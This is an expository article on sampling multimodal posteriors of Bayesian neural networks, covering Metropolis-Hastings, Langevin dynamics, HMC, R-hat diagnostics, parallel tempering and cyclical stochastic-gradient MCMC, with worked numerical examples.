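# Sampling Multimodal Posteriors of Large Neural Networks

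## Posteriors over network weights and why chains get stuck

A neural network turns an input into a prediction using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training looks for one good setting of those weights. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over all possible settings, called the posterior. The posterior assigns higher probability to settings that fit the training data well and were plausible beforehand. Its main appeal is that predictions reflect uncertainty. When plausible settings give different predictions for an input, the averaged prediction becomes less confident, which gives the user some warning that the data don't determine the answer.

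For a network of practical size, nobody can compute averages over the posterior exactly. One remedy is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that move step by step through weight space (the space of all weight settings) and, given unlimited time, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each run is called a chain. The posterior of a neural network usually has many separate regions of high probability, and in limited time a chain tends to stay in the first one it reaches. Even a network in *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) with one input, two hidden neurons and seven parameters has a posterior with eight such regions. Some of these regions are relabellings of one another, in which hidden neurons have swapped places and the predictions stay the same, but in general not all regions need be relabellings.

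"Mode" usually means a peak of the density. In *The MCMC convergence graph*, Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026) instead use it to mean a well-separated region that a chain does not leave within a feasible run. Such a region may contain several local peaks, as long as the chain can move between them. This definition depends on the sampler and the computing budget as well as the posterior, which is awkward for theory but matches the problem practitioners face.

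### From weights to predictions

Let $w$ stand for the weights and $D$ for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior up to a constant:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w).$$

The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the observed training outputs under a network with weights $w$. The prior $p(w)$ expresses which weights seemed plausible before seeing the data; a Gaussian centred on zero is a common choice. The posterior's normalizing constant is the integral of their product over all possible weights, which is intractable. Sampling doesn't require this constant, because samplers use only ratios of posterior densities or gradients of the log density, neither of which depends on it.

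To predict the output $y$ for a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all weight settings, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the Bayesian model average, and a sampler approximates it with $S$ draws $w_1, \dots, w_S$ from the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s).$$

More draws improve the approximation only if they come from the whole posterior. If they all come from one mode, the sum converges to the average over that mode, and running the chain longer makes the estimate of that average more precise without bringing it closer to the posterior average.

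For a classifier, entropy offers a way to put a figure on the resulting uncertainty. The entropy of a predictive distribution is $H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, summed over the classes, in bits. It splits into two parts:

$$H\big[p(y \mid x, D)\big] = \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\, H\big[p(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The last term is the average entropy of the individual networks, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reasons that fixing a single hypothesis removes any doubt about the hypothesis, so the entropy that remains must be noise in the outcome itself. The remainder is the mutual information between the weights and the output. It measures how much the plausible networks disagree and represents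 epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) traces the use of this split in machine learning to Houlsby and colleagues (2011) and Depeweg and colleagues (2018), and recent papers such as *JUCAL* (2026) still describe it as widely adopted. But Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that the two labels conflate distinct concepts, including a model's state of information, its predictive performance and the spread of the data.

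Sampling from only one mode can underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a posterior has two modes, each with a mode weight (its share of the total posterior probability) of one half. Every network in the first mode gives a certain photograph a 0.95 probability of showing a cat, and every network in the second gives it 0.05. The model average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each network has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the aleatoric part is 0.29 bits and the epistemic part is 0.71. A chain stuck in the first mode produces a probability of 0.95, with a total uncertainty of 0.29 bits and an epistemic uncertainty of zero. Its user would conclude that more data could not change the prediction, although half the posterior favours the opposite answer.

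### How the samplers move

The simplest posterior that traps a chain has one parameter and two equal modes:

$$\pi(x) = \tfrac12 N(x; -5, 1) + \tfrac12 N(x; 5, 1).$$

We can treat $x$ as the only weight of a very small network. The density is about 0.2 at each peak and about 0.0000015 midway between them, at $x = 0$, which is $2e^{-12.5}$, or about 7 millionths, of the peak density. The strip between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ holds 3.4 millionths of the total probability. A chain that moves by less than one unit at a time has to land in that strip to cross, and a chain that samples $\pi$ correctly lands there 3.4 times in a million iterations on average. That is about one iteration in 300,000, and crossings are less frequent because after many visits to the strip the chain returns to the side it came from.

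**Metropolis-Hastings.** The random-walk version of this algorithm repeats a short routine. From the current setting $\theta$ it adds Gaussian noise to obtain a proposal $\theta'$, then computes the ratio $\pi(\theta')/\pi(\theta)$. If the ratio is 1 or more, the chain moves to the proposal. If it is less than 1, the chain moves with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stays put and counts its current setting once more. For proposals that favour one direction over another, the general rule includes a correction, with $q(\theta' \mid \theta)$ as the density of proposing $\theta'$ from $\theta$:

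$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(\theta')\, q(\theta \mid \theta')}{\pi(\theta)\, q(\theta' \mid \theta)}\right).$$

Suppose a chain at $x = -5$ proposes five consecutive one-unit steps to the right. The acceptance probabilities are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.02. Their product is the same 7 millionths, which doesn't include the probability of proposing five steps to the right in the first place.

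**Langevin dynamics.** A random walk ignores the slope of the density. Langevin dynamics uses it, with a step size $\epsilon$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\epsilon}{2} \nabla \log \pi(\theta_t) + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0, \epsilon).$$

The gradient term pushes the chain towards higher density, and the noise term keeps it from settling on the peak. With the two in this proportion, the spread of the samples matches the spread of the posterior, apart from an error due to the finite step. A Metropolis-Hastings test after each step removes that error. In the example, the gradient at $x = -2$ is $-3$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the drift is 0.15 to the left, back towards $-5$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. The drift points left until the midpoint. The gradient guides a chain around its current mode but gives almost no information about the other one.

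**Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).** For a network with $N$ training examples, each Langevin step needs a gradient over all of them. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced it with an estimate from a random batch of $n$ examples, scaled up by $N/n$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\epsilon_t}{2}\left(\nabla \log p(\theta_t) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \log p(x_{ti} \mid \theta_t)\right) + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0, \epsilon_t).$$

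Here $x_{ti}$ is the $i$-th example in the batch at step $t$. The step sizes shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The deliberately added noise has variance $\epsilon_t$, while the noise from the batches has variance proportional to $\epsilon_t^2$, so the added noise dominates as the steps shrink. The rejection rate of a Metropolis-Hastings test would also fall to zero, so Welling and Teh leave the test out, which avoids a pass over the whole dataset at every step.

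However, smaller steps also slow mixing, which is the chain's movement through the posterior as a whole. Practitioners often hold the step size constant instead, and then neither source of error vanishes. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) call such methods fundamentally biased because they skip the correction step and the batch noise shifts the distribution they settle into.

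Welling and Teh tested SGLD on a two-parameter posterior with peaks near (0, 1) and (1, −1), using 100 data points. After 10,000 sweeps through the data, one example at a time, the estimated posterior was very accurate. But this took a million updates in two dimensions, with peaks only about two units apart. By the practical definition above, the two peaks count as a single mode. The experiment is good evidence that SGLD can cross a low barrier, but it has little bearing on a gap like the one between $-5$ and $5$.

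**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC).** This is the method that researchers usually treat as the reference for accuracy. It pictures the current setting as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is $U(\theta) = -\log \pi(\theta)$, so that probable settings lie in valleys. Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, describes each iteration as follows:

1. Draw a fresh momentum $p$ from a Gaussian, independently of the position. The kinetic energy is $K(p) = \tfrac12 \lVert p \rVert^2$ and the total energy is $H = U + K$.
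2. Simulate the ball's motion for $L$ "leapfrog" steps of size $\epsilon$. Each one changes the momentum by half a step, $p \leftarrow p - \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(\theta)$, then the position by a full step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon p$, then the momentum by another half step.
3. Accept the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$; otherwise stay at the starting position.

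Exact motion would conserve the total energy, so every proposal would be accepted. Leapfrog steps introduce a small error that usually stays bounded, so HMC can travel far in a consistent direction and still have most of its proposals accepted. Within a mode, this is a large improvement over a random walk. Neal compared trajectories of 20 leapfrog steps with runs of 20 random-walk updates on a two-dimensional Gaussian with a correlation of 0.98. HMC moved much further and rejected 9% of its proposals, compared with 37% for the random walk.

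Energy conservation also limits where HMC can go. A ball climbs only as high as its total energy allows, and that energy changes only when the algorithm draws a new momentum. In the example, the ridge at $x = 0$ is 11.8 units above the valley floor at $x = -5$. A ball starting on the floor needs a momentum above 4.86 to cross the ridge, and a draw from a standard Gaussian is that large about six times in ten million. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) accordingly classifies HMC as a local sampler, which explores efficiently within a basin but is unreliable at crossing barriers.

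Sampling a network's posterior also takes so much computation that few attempts are practical. In *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal (2022) reported that 500 iterations took 11 days on one graphics processor for a network of 239,370 parameters on the CIFAR-10 image set. Izmailov and colleagues used 512 of Google's specialised processors on the same image set, took 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample, and kept 240 samples from each of three chains.

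### HMC against a random walk

HMC is much better than a random walk within a mode, but it need not be better at moving between modes. Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith (2018) proved this in *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk on multimodal densities?* They studied an equal mixture of $N(-1, \sigma^2)$ and $N(1, \sigma^2)$ as $\sigma$ shrinks and the modes become more isolated. The running example is the same mixture on a different scale, with $\sigma = 1/5$. They measured speed by the spectral gap, a number between 0 and 1 whose inverse indicates roughly how many steps a chain needs to forget where it started. With both algorithms tuned to work well inside one mode, both gaps shrink like $e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$. The random-walk result comes from their companion paper, *Simple Conditions for Metastability of Continuous Markov Chains* (2018). Only the exponential rates are shown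 to match, so HMC may still be faster or slower by a factor that grows more slowly.

The proof rests on a bound that is useful in its own right. Let $A$ be the region around one mode and $T$ the simulated time of a trajectory. For a chain that already samples correctly, the probability that one HMC trajectory carries it from inside $A$ to outside is at most

$$\frac{T}{2} \cdot \frac{\int_{\partial A} \pi}{\pi(A)},$$

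where the integral runs over the boundary of $A$. In the running example the boundary is the single point $x = 0$ and $\pi(A)$ is one half, which gives about $1.5 \times 10^{-6} \times T$. A natural choice of $T$ for a Gaussian of unit width is $\pi/2$ (here the number 3.14… divided by two), because that time yields an independent draw from the Gaussian. The bound then allows one crossing per 430,000 trajectories at best. Longer trajectories raise the bound only in proportion to $T$, and the computing cost rises in proportion too, so tuning the length gains next to nothing.

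Oddly, a random walk has more room for improvement. Mangoubi and colleagues point out that on the mixture centred at $\pm 1$, a very wide proposal sometimes jumps straight from one mode to the other, which removes the exponential slowdown. But choosing such a proposal requires knowing roughly where the modes are, and in a space of many thousands of weights a blind jump has almost no chance of landing in one.

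The paper notes that its theorem concerns an idealised HMC that solves the equations of motion exactly. The theorem does not formally cover the no-U-turn sampler, a popular variant that chooses its own trajectory length, although the paper suggests that similar bounds would hold there. The paper also notes that HMC may outperform the random walk when one mode is long and thin, because the random walk can then spend more time traversing that mode than escaping from the other. Neural network posteriors may not resemble isolated Gaussian bumps at all. If corridors of high density connect the regions, the boundary integral is no longer tiny and the bound permits frequent crossings.

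### What the chains reveal, and what they hide

The standard check on a set of chains is R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, give the formula. For $M$ chains of $K$ draws each, let $\bar\theta_m$ be the mean of chain $m$, $\bar\theta$ the overall mean, and $W$ the average of the variances inside the chains. Then

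$$B = \frac{K}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\bar\theta_m - \bar\theta)^2, \qquad \hat R = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{K-1}{K} W + \frac{1}{K} B}{W}}.$$

If all the chains sample the same distribution, R-hat approaches 1. Suppose one chain sits in the mode at $-5$ and another in the mode at $5$. The variance within each is 1, $B/K$ is $25 + 25 = 50$, and R-hat is $\sqrt{51}$, about 7.1. Vehtari and colleagues split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains to detect drift within a chain, which gives a value of about 5.9. Both values are far above the older threshold of 1.1, and Vehtari and colleagues recommend using a sample only if R-hat is below 1.01.

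R-hat can reveal a second mode only if at least one chain has found it. Vehtari and colleagues advise running at least four chains. If four chains start at random and each is equally likely to fall into either of two modes, the probability that all four land in the same one is $2 \times (1/2)^4$, or one in eight. R-hat is then close to 1 even though the chains have missed half the posterior. Running eight chains would lower the risk to one in 128. These figures assume that the two modes are equally easy to find. If only one start in twenty leads to a mode, four chains will all miss it about 81% of the time. A high R-hat is ambiguous too. Gu and colleagues note that it can result from chains settling in different modes, a few stray chains, or slow movement by every chain on a posterior with only one mode.

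R-hat also depends on the quantity it is computed for. If the predictions of the one-weight network depend only on $|x|$, the two stuck chains give the same predictions, and R-hat is near 1 for the predictions but 7 for the weight. Real networks show a milder version of this. In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), diagnostics indicate reasonably good mixing for the outputs but are generally weaker for the weights. Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, found that chains can fail to converge in weight space within a fixed run even when the network has fewer than a hundred parameters, yet chains that had not converged gave highly accurate predictions on classification tasks. Failure in weight space is therefore weak evidence of failure in function space, the space of the predictions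 that the weights produce. However, accurate predictions do not prove good coverage, because a chain stuck in one mode may classify most inputs correctly and still understate the uncertainty on the rest.

A sampler that finds every mode must still weight them correctly. If the modes at $-5$ and $5$ in the example instead have weights 0.9 and 0.1, the true mean is $-4$, but pooling one stuck chain from each mode in equal parts gives a mean of 0. For the photograph of the cat, the correct average is now 0.86, with an epistemic part of 0.30 bits, but the pooled chains again give 0.5 and 0.71 bits. Missing a mode can make a network's predictions overconfident, while giving a minor mode too much weight can make them underconfident. R-hat can't detect the wrong weights, because the two stuck chains look exactly as they did when the weights were equal. Running more chains doesn't help either if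 their starting points are spread evenly over both sides, because half of them will still end up in the mode with weight 0.1.

Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020) explain in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* that the correct weight of a mode is the integral of the posterior density over it, which is hard to compute even after a sampler has found the mode. They acknowledge that an equal-weight average of stuck chains can outperform any single chain, but see no general justification for weighting the chains equally.

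An experiment in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (2026) measures missed modes and wrong mode weights separately. Its target is a mixture model in which swapping the labels of the two components produces two modes of exactly equal weight, so the correct weights are known. Over 100 runs, one mode-crossing sampler, MAD-Path, found both modes every time and estimated their weights as nearly equal. The competing sampler, APT-DEO, missed a mode in 6% of runs. In the other 94% it found both, but the estimated weights were often far from equal, an error that counting modes would not detect.

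Poor movement inside a mode is a separate problem, and it can occur even when there is only one mode. A random walk with steps of 0.01 needs on the order of 10,000 iterations to travel one standard deviation within the bump at $-5$, so a short run gives a poor estimate of even that mode's width. Better gradients, longer trajectories and step sizes adapted to each weight all help, and HMC owes its reputation largely to how well it moves within a mode. Yao and colleagues found good mixing within chains fairly easy to achieve in most of their simulations, and mixing between chains much harder.

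Some researchers use samplers that cross between modes or move many points at once, as *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (2026) does on a network with 550 parameters. Yao and colleagues leave the chains stuck and decide afterwards how much weight to give each one. Izmailov and colleagues argue that one long HMC chain can represent the posterior about as well as several shorter ones. Others sample only around a single trained network because they think wider coverage is not worth the extra computation.

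## The case for samplers that cross between modes

The most direct way to fix a stuck chain is to use a sampler that can cross between modes. On this view, the posterior determines how much each mode should count, and a good sampler visits every mode in proportion to its probability. A chain that crosses freely does this without anyone having to calculate those probabilities. If one mode holds 90% of the probability, the chain spends about 90% of its time there. When chains are stuck, the share of them in each mode need not match that mode's probability. Statisticians and physicists have worked on mode-crossing samplers since the 1980s and can prove that they work for some kinds of posterior, but there is much less evidence from neural networks.

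### A ladder of temperatures

The standard method is parallel tempering, often called replica exchange. *Non-Reversible Parallel Tempering* (Syed, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues, 2019) traces it to independent papers by Geyer (1991) and by Hukushima and Nemoto (1996), with a related proposal by Swendsen and Wang (1986).

The method uses the energy $U(\theta) = -\log \pi(\theta)$ from HMC and adds a temperature $T$. A chain at temperature $T$ samples from a density proportional to $e^{-U(\theta)/T}$. At $T = 1$ this is the posterior, and higher temperatures flatten it. In the one-weight example with modes at $-5$ and $5$, the density midway between the modes is 7 millionths of the peak density when $T = 1$ and 31% of the peak density when $T = 10$. A chain at $T = 10$ moves easily between the modes, but it samples the flattened density instead of the posterior.

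Parallel tempering runs several chains at once, each at its own rung on a ladder of temperatures from 1 upwards. Every chain makes ordinary moves, for instance with HMC. From time to time the algorithm proposes that two neighbouring chains exchange their current settings, and it accepts the swap with probability

$$\min\left(1, \exp\left[\left(\frac{1}{T_1} - \frac{1}{T_2}\right)(U_1 - U_2)\right]\right),$$

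where chain 1 is the colder of the two. This is a Metropolis-Hastings test for the pair, so each chain still samples its own distribution correctly. Only the draws from the chain at $T = 1$ count as posterior samples.

Suppose a cold chain runs at $T_1 = 1$ and a hot one at $T_2 = 10$, with energy measured from the valley floor. If the cold chain is at $x = -6.5$, with energy 1.125, and the hot chain is at $x = 5.5$, with energy 0.125, the exponent is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. This is positive, so the swap is certain, and the cold chain moves to the other mode without climbing the ridge. If the cold chain is instead at $x = -5.5$, with energy 0.125, and the hot chain is on the ridge at $x = 0$, with energy 11.8, the exponent is $-10.5$ and the swap probability is about one in 37,000.

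Intermediate temperatures make it easier for a setting to reach the chain at $T = 1$. With the same two energies, a swap between chains at $T = 3$ and $T = 10$ has a probability of 6.5%. After the swap, the setting at $x = 0$ can move into one of the modes while it is at $T = 3$ and pass down to $T = 1$ later.

### Round trips

The cold chain reaches a new mode only when a setting travels all the way down the ladder. Syed and colleagues therefore judge a tempering scheme by its round trips, in which a setting travels from the hottest rung to the coldest and back. On a small model of a magnet, they found a correlation of 0.81 between the number of round trips and the number of effectively independent samples, both per unit of computation.

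Swaps can run in parallel if no chain belongs to two pairs at once. With rungs numbered from 0, the algorithm can attempt either the even pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on) or the odd pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on). If it picks one group at random each time, a setting performs a random walk and takes on the order of $N^2$ attempts to climb a ladder of $N$ steps. For example, after a setting moves from rung 2 to rung 3, half the time the algorithm picks the even pairs again, and the next swap takes the setting back to rung 2.

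Okabe and colleagues proposed in 2001 to alternate strictly between even and odd pairs. After moving from rung 2 to rung 3, the setting next gets a chance to move to rung 4. It keeps its direction until a swap fails or it reaches the end of the ladder. For a ladder of $N + 1$ chains, let $r_i$ be the probability of rejecting a swap at step $i$, and let $E = \sum_i r_i/(1 - r_i)$. Syed and colleagues show that the algorithm completes one round trip, on average, every

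$$2N + 2E \ \text{ iterations (random choice)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2 + 2E \ \text{ iterations (alternation)}.$$

With 11 chains and a 20% rejection probability at each step, $E$ is 2.5, and a round trip takes 25 iterations with random choice and 7 with alternation. Putting 31 chains on the same ladder brings neighbours closer together and lowers the rejection probability to about 6.7%. A round trip then takes 64 iterations with random choice and 6.3 with alternation. The older advice was to space the temperatures so that only 20–40% of swaps succeed, because extra chains slowed the random walk. With alternation, extra chains don't reduce the round-trip rate, provided each has its own processor.

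Adding more temperatures to the ladder brings diminishing returns. However finely the ladder is divided, the rejection probabilities add up to roughly the same total, $\Lambda$, which Syed and colleagues call the communication barrier. Round trips can happen at most once every $2 + 2\Lambda$ iterations. Under simplifying assumptions, $\Lambda$ hardly depends on the number of modes but grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. For a posterior shaped like a single Gaussian in $d$ dimensions and a ladder from $T = 1$ to $T = 10$, their formula gives about $0.92\sqrt{d}$. With a hundred weights, round trips could happen at most about once every 20 iterations. With a million, the limit would be about once every 1,840 iterations, and the ladder would need more than 900 chains, each holding a full copy of the network.

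The analysis assumes that the chains have reached their target distributions, and that the ordinary moves between swaps make a chain's new energy independent of its old one. Syed and colleagues admit that the assumption about energies fails in practice, but their predictions still matched experiments closely. One reason is that energy is a single number, which can vary freely while the chain stays in one mode. The assumption that the chains start from their target distributions is harder to ignore here, because a round trip shows only that a setting reached the top of the ladder, where it could have moved to another mode, and not that the hot chain ever visits every mode.

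### Narrow modes that vanish when heated

Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions*, worked out when tempering is sure to succeed. They divide the space into regions with one mode each, and call mixing rapid if the spectral gap shrinks only polynomially as the problem grows. It is "torpid" if the gap shrinks exponentially. Tempering mixes rapidly under these conditions:

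- every chain mixes rapidly within each region;
- the hottest chain moves rapidly between regions;
- the distributions at neighbouring temperatures overlap enough for swaps to succeed;
- no region's share of the probability is much smaller at high temperatures than at low ones.

They apply this to two Gaussians of equal width in $M$ dimensions, a high-dimensional version of the running example. A local random walk takes exponentially long to sample the pair, but tempering with $M + 1$ temperatures, spaced geometrically from $M$ down to 1, takes polynomial time. The result also covers two modes of unequal weight, with roughly twice as many temperatures.

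Ge, Lee and Risteski (2017), in *Beyond Log-concavity*, gave a guarantee for mixtures of any number of Gaussians, again all of the same width. They used simulated tempering, in which a single chain moves up and down the ladder. To spend enough time at each temperature, the chain needs the normalizing constants of the flattened densities, which the algorithm estimates one rung at a time, starting from the hottest. Their bound on the running time grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error. *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (2025) improves this to a power of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, while keeping the growth polynomial in the dimension and in the distance between modes.

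The assumption of equal widths matters a great deal. Suppose two Gaussian modes each hold half the posterior, but one is narrower than the other by a factor $s$ in every direction. To hold the same probability in less space, the narrow mode must be taller. Heating shrinks its advantage in height and leaves its disadvantage in width. As long as the modes stay apart, the probability of the narrow mode at temperature $T$, relative to the wide one, is

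$$s^{\,d(1 - 1/T)}.$$

With $s = 1/2$ and $T = 10$, the ratio is about 1 in 500 in ten dimensions and $8 \times 10^{-28}$ in a hundred. In a hundred dimensions, the hot chain therefore never enters the narrow mode and can't pass samples from it to the colder chains. Lowering the top temperature doesn't help much. At $T = 1.1$ in a hundred dimensions, the narrow mode has only 0.2% of the wide mode's probability, and the barrier between them is only a tenth lower than at $T = 1$.

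Woodard (2007) proved in *Conditions for Rapid and Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering* that this failure is general for mixtures of two such Gaussians. As the dimension grows, mixing is torpid regardless of the number and choice of temperatures. Woodard, Schmidler and Huber trace the problem to how "spiky" a mode is in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering*, a companion to the 2009 paper, and warn that the usual convergence diagnostics will fail to detect it. R-hat, for example, cannot detect a mode that every chain misses.

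In a neural network's posterior, modes that are relabellings of one another have exactly the same shape, so heating doesn't change their relative weights, but moving between them doesn't change the predictions either. The other modes are the ones worth reaching, and they may have different widths. In high dimensions, even a tiny difference in width can make heating change their relative weights drastically. If one of two equally weighted modes is 1% narrower in each of 10,000 directions, heating to $T = 10$ reduces its relative probability to about $5 \times 10^{-40}$.

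Woodard and colleagues note that the intermediate distributions need not be flattened copies of the posterior. In principle, one could design them so that each mode's weight stays constant across them. The obvious way to do that requires knowing the locations and widths of the modes, which is most of what the sampler is meant to find.

### Noise in the swap test

In early work on small networks, Chandra, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *Langevin-gradient parallel tempering for Bayesian neural learning*, combined parallel tempering with Langevin proposals for networks with one hidden layer. They reported better predictions than related methods on time series and classification problems. For larger datasets, samplers estimate the energy from a small batch, as SGLD does with the gradient. Luo, Zhang and Liu (2018), in *Parallel-tempered Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Approximate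 Multimodal Posterior Sampling*, designed a tempering method for such noisy estimates. It sampled several isolated modes accurately, but the targets were mixtures of four and five Gaussians in one and two dimensions, with noise of variance 0.25.

Noise in the energy biases the swaps. The exponential in the swap rule magnifies an error in one direction more than it shrinks an equal error in the other, so noisy estimates give the cold chain too many settings from the hot one. Let $\delta = 1/T_1 - 1/T_2$, and suppose each energy estimate $\hat U$ has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Li, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Replica Exchange Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, describe the usual correction, which dates from 2020:

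$$\min\left(1, \exp\left[\delta\left(\hat U_1 - \hat U_2 - \delta\sigma^2\right)\right]\right).$$

The exponential now has the right average, but Li and colleagues point out that capping it at 1 leaves a bias in the other direction, so the rule accepts too few swaps.

The corrected rule can reject most of the swaps that would be accepted without noise. If chains at $T = 1$ and $T = 10$ have settings with exactly the same energy, a swap would be certain without noise. The corrected rule accepts 52% of such swaps when $\sigma = 1$, 5.6% when $\sigma = 3$ and 0.15% when $\sigma = 5$. For a real network, $\sigma$ is much larger. With 50,000 training images, a standard deviation of 0.5 in the loss per image, and batches of 256 images, the energy estimate for the whole dataset has a standard deviation of about 1,560.

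Swaps become feasible again only if neighbouring temperatures are extremely close, which requires many chains. In *Non-reversible Parallel Tempering for Deep Posterior Approximation*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) derived that the best number of chains is between a third and a half of $(\sigma/T)\log(T_{\max}/T_{\min})$. With $\sigma = 1{,}560$, $T$ near 1 and a top temperature of 10, this is between 1,200 and 1,800. Their own estimate, based on noise measured on ResNet20 (a 20-layer image classifier) with CIFAR-100 (a set of images in 100 classes), was in the order of thousands, which they regard as out of reach on a limited budget.

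### Crossing without swaps

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, avoid swaps altogether. Their method uses one chain and repeatedly raises and lowers its step size. With $K$ iterations in total, $M$ cycles and an initial step size of $\alpha_0$, the step size at iteration $k$ is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left[\cos\left(\frac{\pi \,\mathrm{mod}(k-1, \lceil K/M \rceil)}{\lceil K/M \rceil}\right) + 1\right].$$

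In each cycle, the step size starts at $\alpha_0$ and falls smoothly almost to zero. Early in the cycle, the algorithm adds no noise and minimizes the energy by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), as in ordinary training. The large steps move the chain out of its current mode. Once the steps are small, the algorithm switches to SGLD, or to a stochastic-gradient version of HMC, and collects samples around the point the chain has reached.

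In the CIFAR-10 experiment (ten image classes), training ran for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, in four cycles of 50. In each cycle, the chain explored for the first 40 epochs, while the step size fell from 0.5 to 0.048, and sampled during the last ten. On CIFAR-100 it explored for 47 epochs and sampled for three. It kept three samples per cycle, or twelve in all.

On a two-dimensional mixture of 25 Gaussians, four ordinary SGLD chains, each run for 50,000 iterations, found four modes in total, while the cyclical version found all 25. On CIFAR-100, the cyclical schedule reduced the test error of SGLD from 23.23% to 20.55%. The samples from different cycles formed four separate clusters in weight space, and the error spiked along the straight line between samples from neighbouring cycles. Samples from an ordinary chain formed one cluster, with no spike in error between them. A curved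 path with low error might still connect the cyclical chain's clusters, but that chain had clearly travelled further than an ordinary one.

A snapshot ensemble uses the same cyclical schedule as cyclical HMC but saves only one trained network at the end of each cycle, with no sampling. On CIFAR-100, a single network trained by SGD with momentum had an error of 22.98%. The snapshot ensemble reduced this to 20.81%, and cyclical HMC to 20.50%. Most of the gain therefore came from visiting several places in weight space, and relatively little from sampling around them. On ImageNet, a much larger image set, cyclical HMC had a slightly better negative log-likelihood than the snapshot ensemble (0.888 against 0.894) and practically the same accuracy.

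Zhang and colleagues present cyclical sampling as a less computationally demanding substitute for parallel chains. On CIFAR-100, one 200-epoch chain of cyclical SGLD had an error of 20.55%, compared with 21.16% for four ordinary 100-epoch chains. Four ordinary 200-epoch chains reached 20.29%, but took four times as much computation as the single cyclical chain. Four 200-epoch cyclical chains reached 19.37%. Critics of single-chain exploration regard it as an inefficient way to collect diverse networks.

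The method does not visit modes in proportion to their weights. In each cycle, an exploration phase of SGD determines which mode is sampled, and how often it reaches a mode need not match that mode's posterior probability. The convergence proof does not cover this phase. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for reweighting the samples, but suggest that equal weights are enough because samples from their networks had similarly high likelihoods. However, a mode's weight depends on its volume as well as its height, and in high dimensions two modes of the same height can differ enormously in volume. The image experiments also sampled from a tempered posterior, because it predicted better, so even perfect weights would have been correct for that distribution rather than the original posterior.

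### Ten chains instead of thousands

Deng and colleagues keep the ladder and the swaps, but adapt both to a small number of chains. When most swaps fail, strict alternation loses its advantage, because a setting that fails to swap reverses direction. If the rejection probability $r$ stays high as the number of chains $P$ grows, the round-trip time again grows as $P^2$.

Their remedy is to give each swap more chances. The algorithm attempts the even pairs for $W$ iterations in a row, then the odd pairs for $W$ iterations, and allows each pair at most one swap per window. A setting now reverses only if all $W$ attempts fail, which has probability $r^W$. The average time for a given setting to complete a round trip is

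$$2WP\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{P-1} \frac{r_i^W}{1 - r_i^W}\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the rejection probability between chains $i$ and $i+1$. Long windows waste time after a successful swap, and short ones cause too many reversals. When all the rejection probabilities equal $r$ and there are at least four chains, the best length is approximately $(\log P + \log\log P)/(-\log r)$, and the round trip takes on the order of $P \log P$ iterations.

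With ten chains and a swap rate of 0.5%, the best window is 626 iterations. The formula gives about 17,600 iterations per round trip, compared with 35,800 for strict alternation, so the improvement with so few chains is about twofold. Deng and colleagues used the same settings in their CIFAR-100 experiment and counted around 11 round trips every 100 epochs, almost twice as many as with strict alternation.

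The windows reduce accuracy because stopping after one success makes the cold chain accept too many settings from the hot one. In a simple two-mode test, longer windows increase this bias. An extra correction removes much of it, but Deng and colleagues suggest skipping the correction when high accuracy isn't needed.

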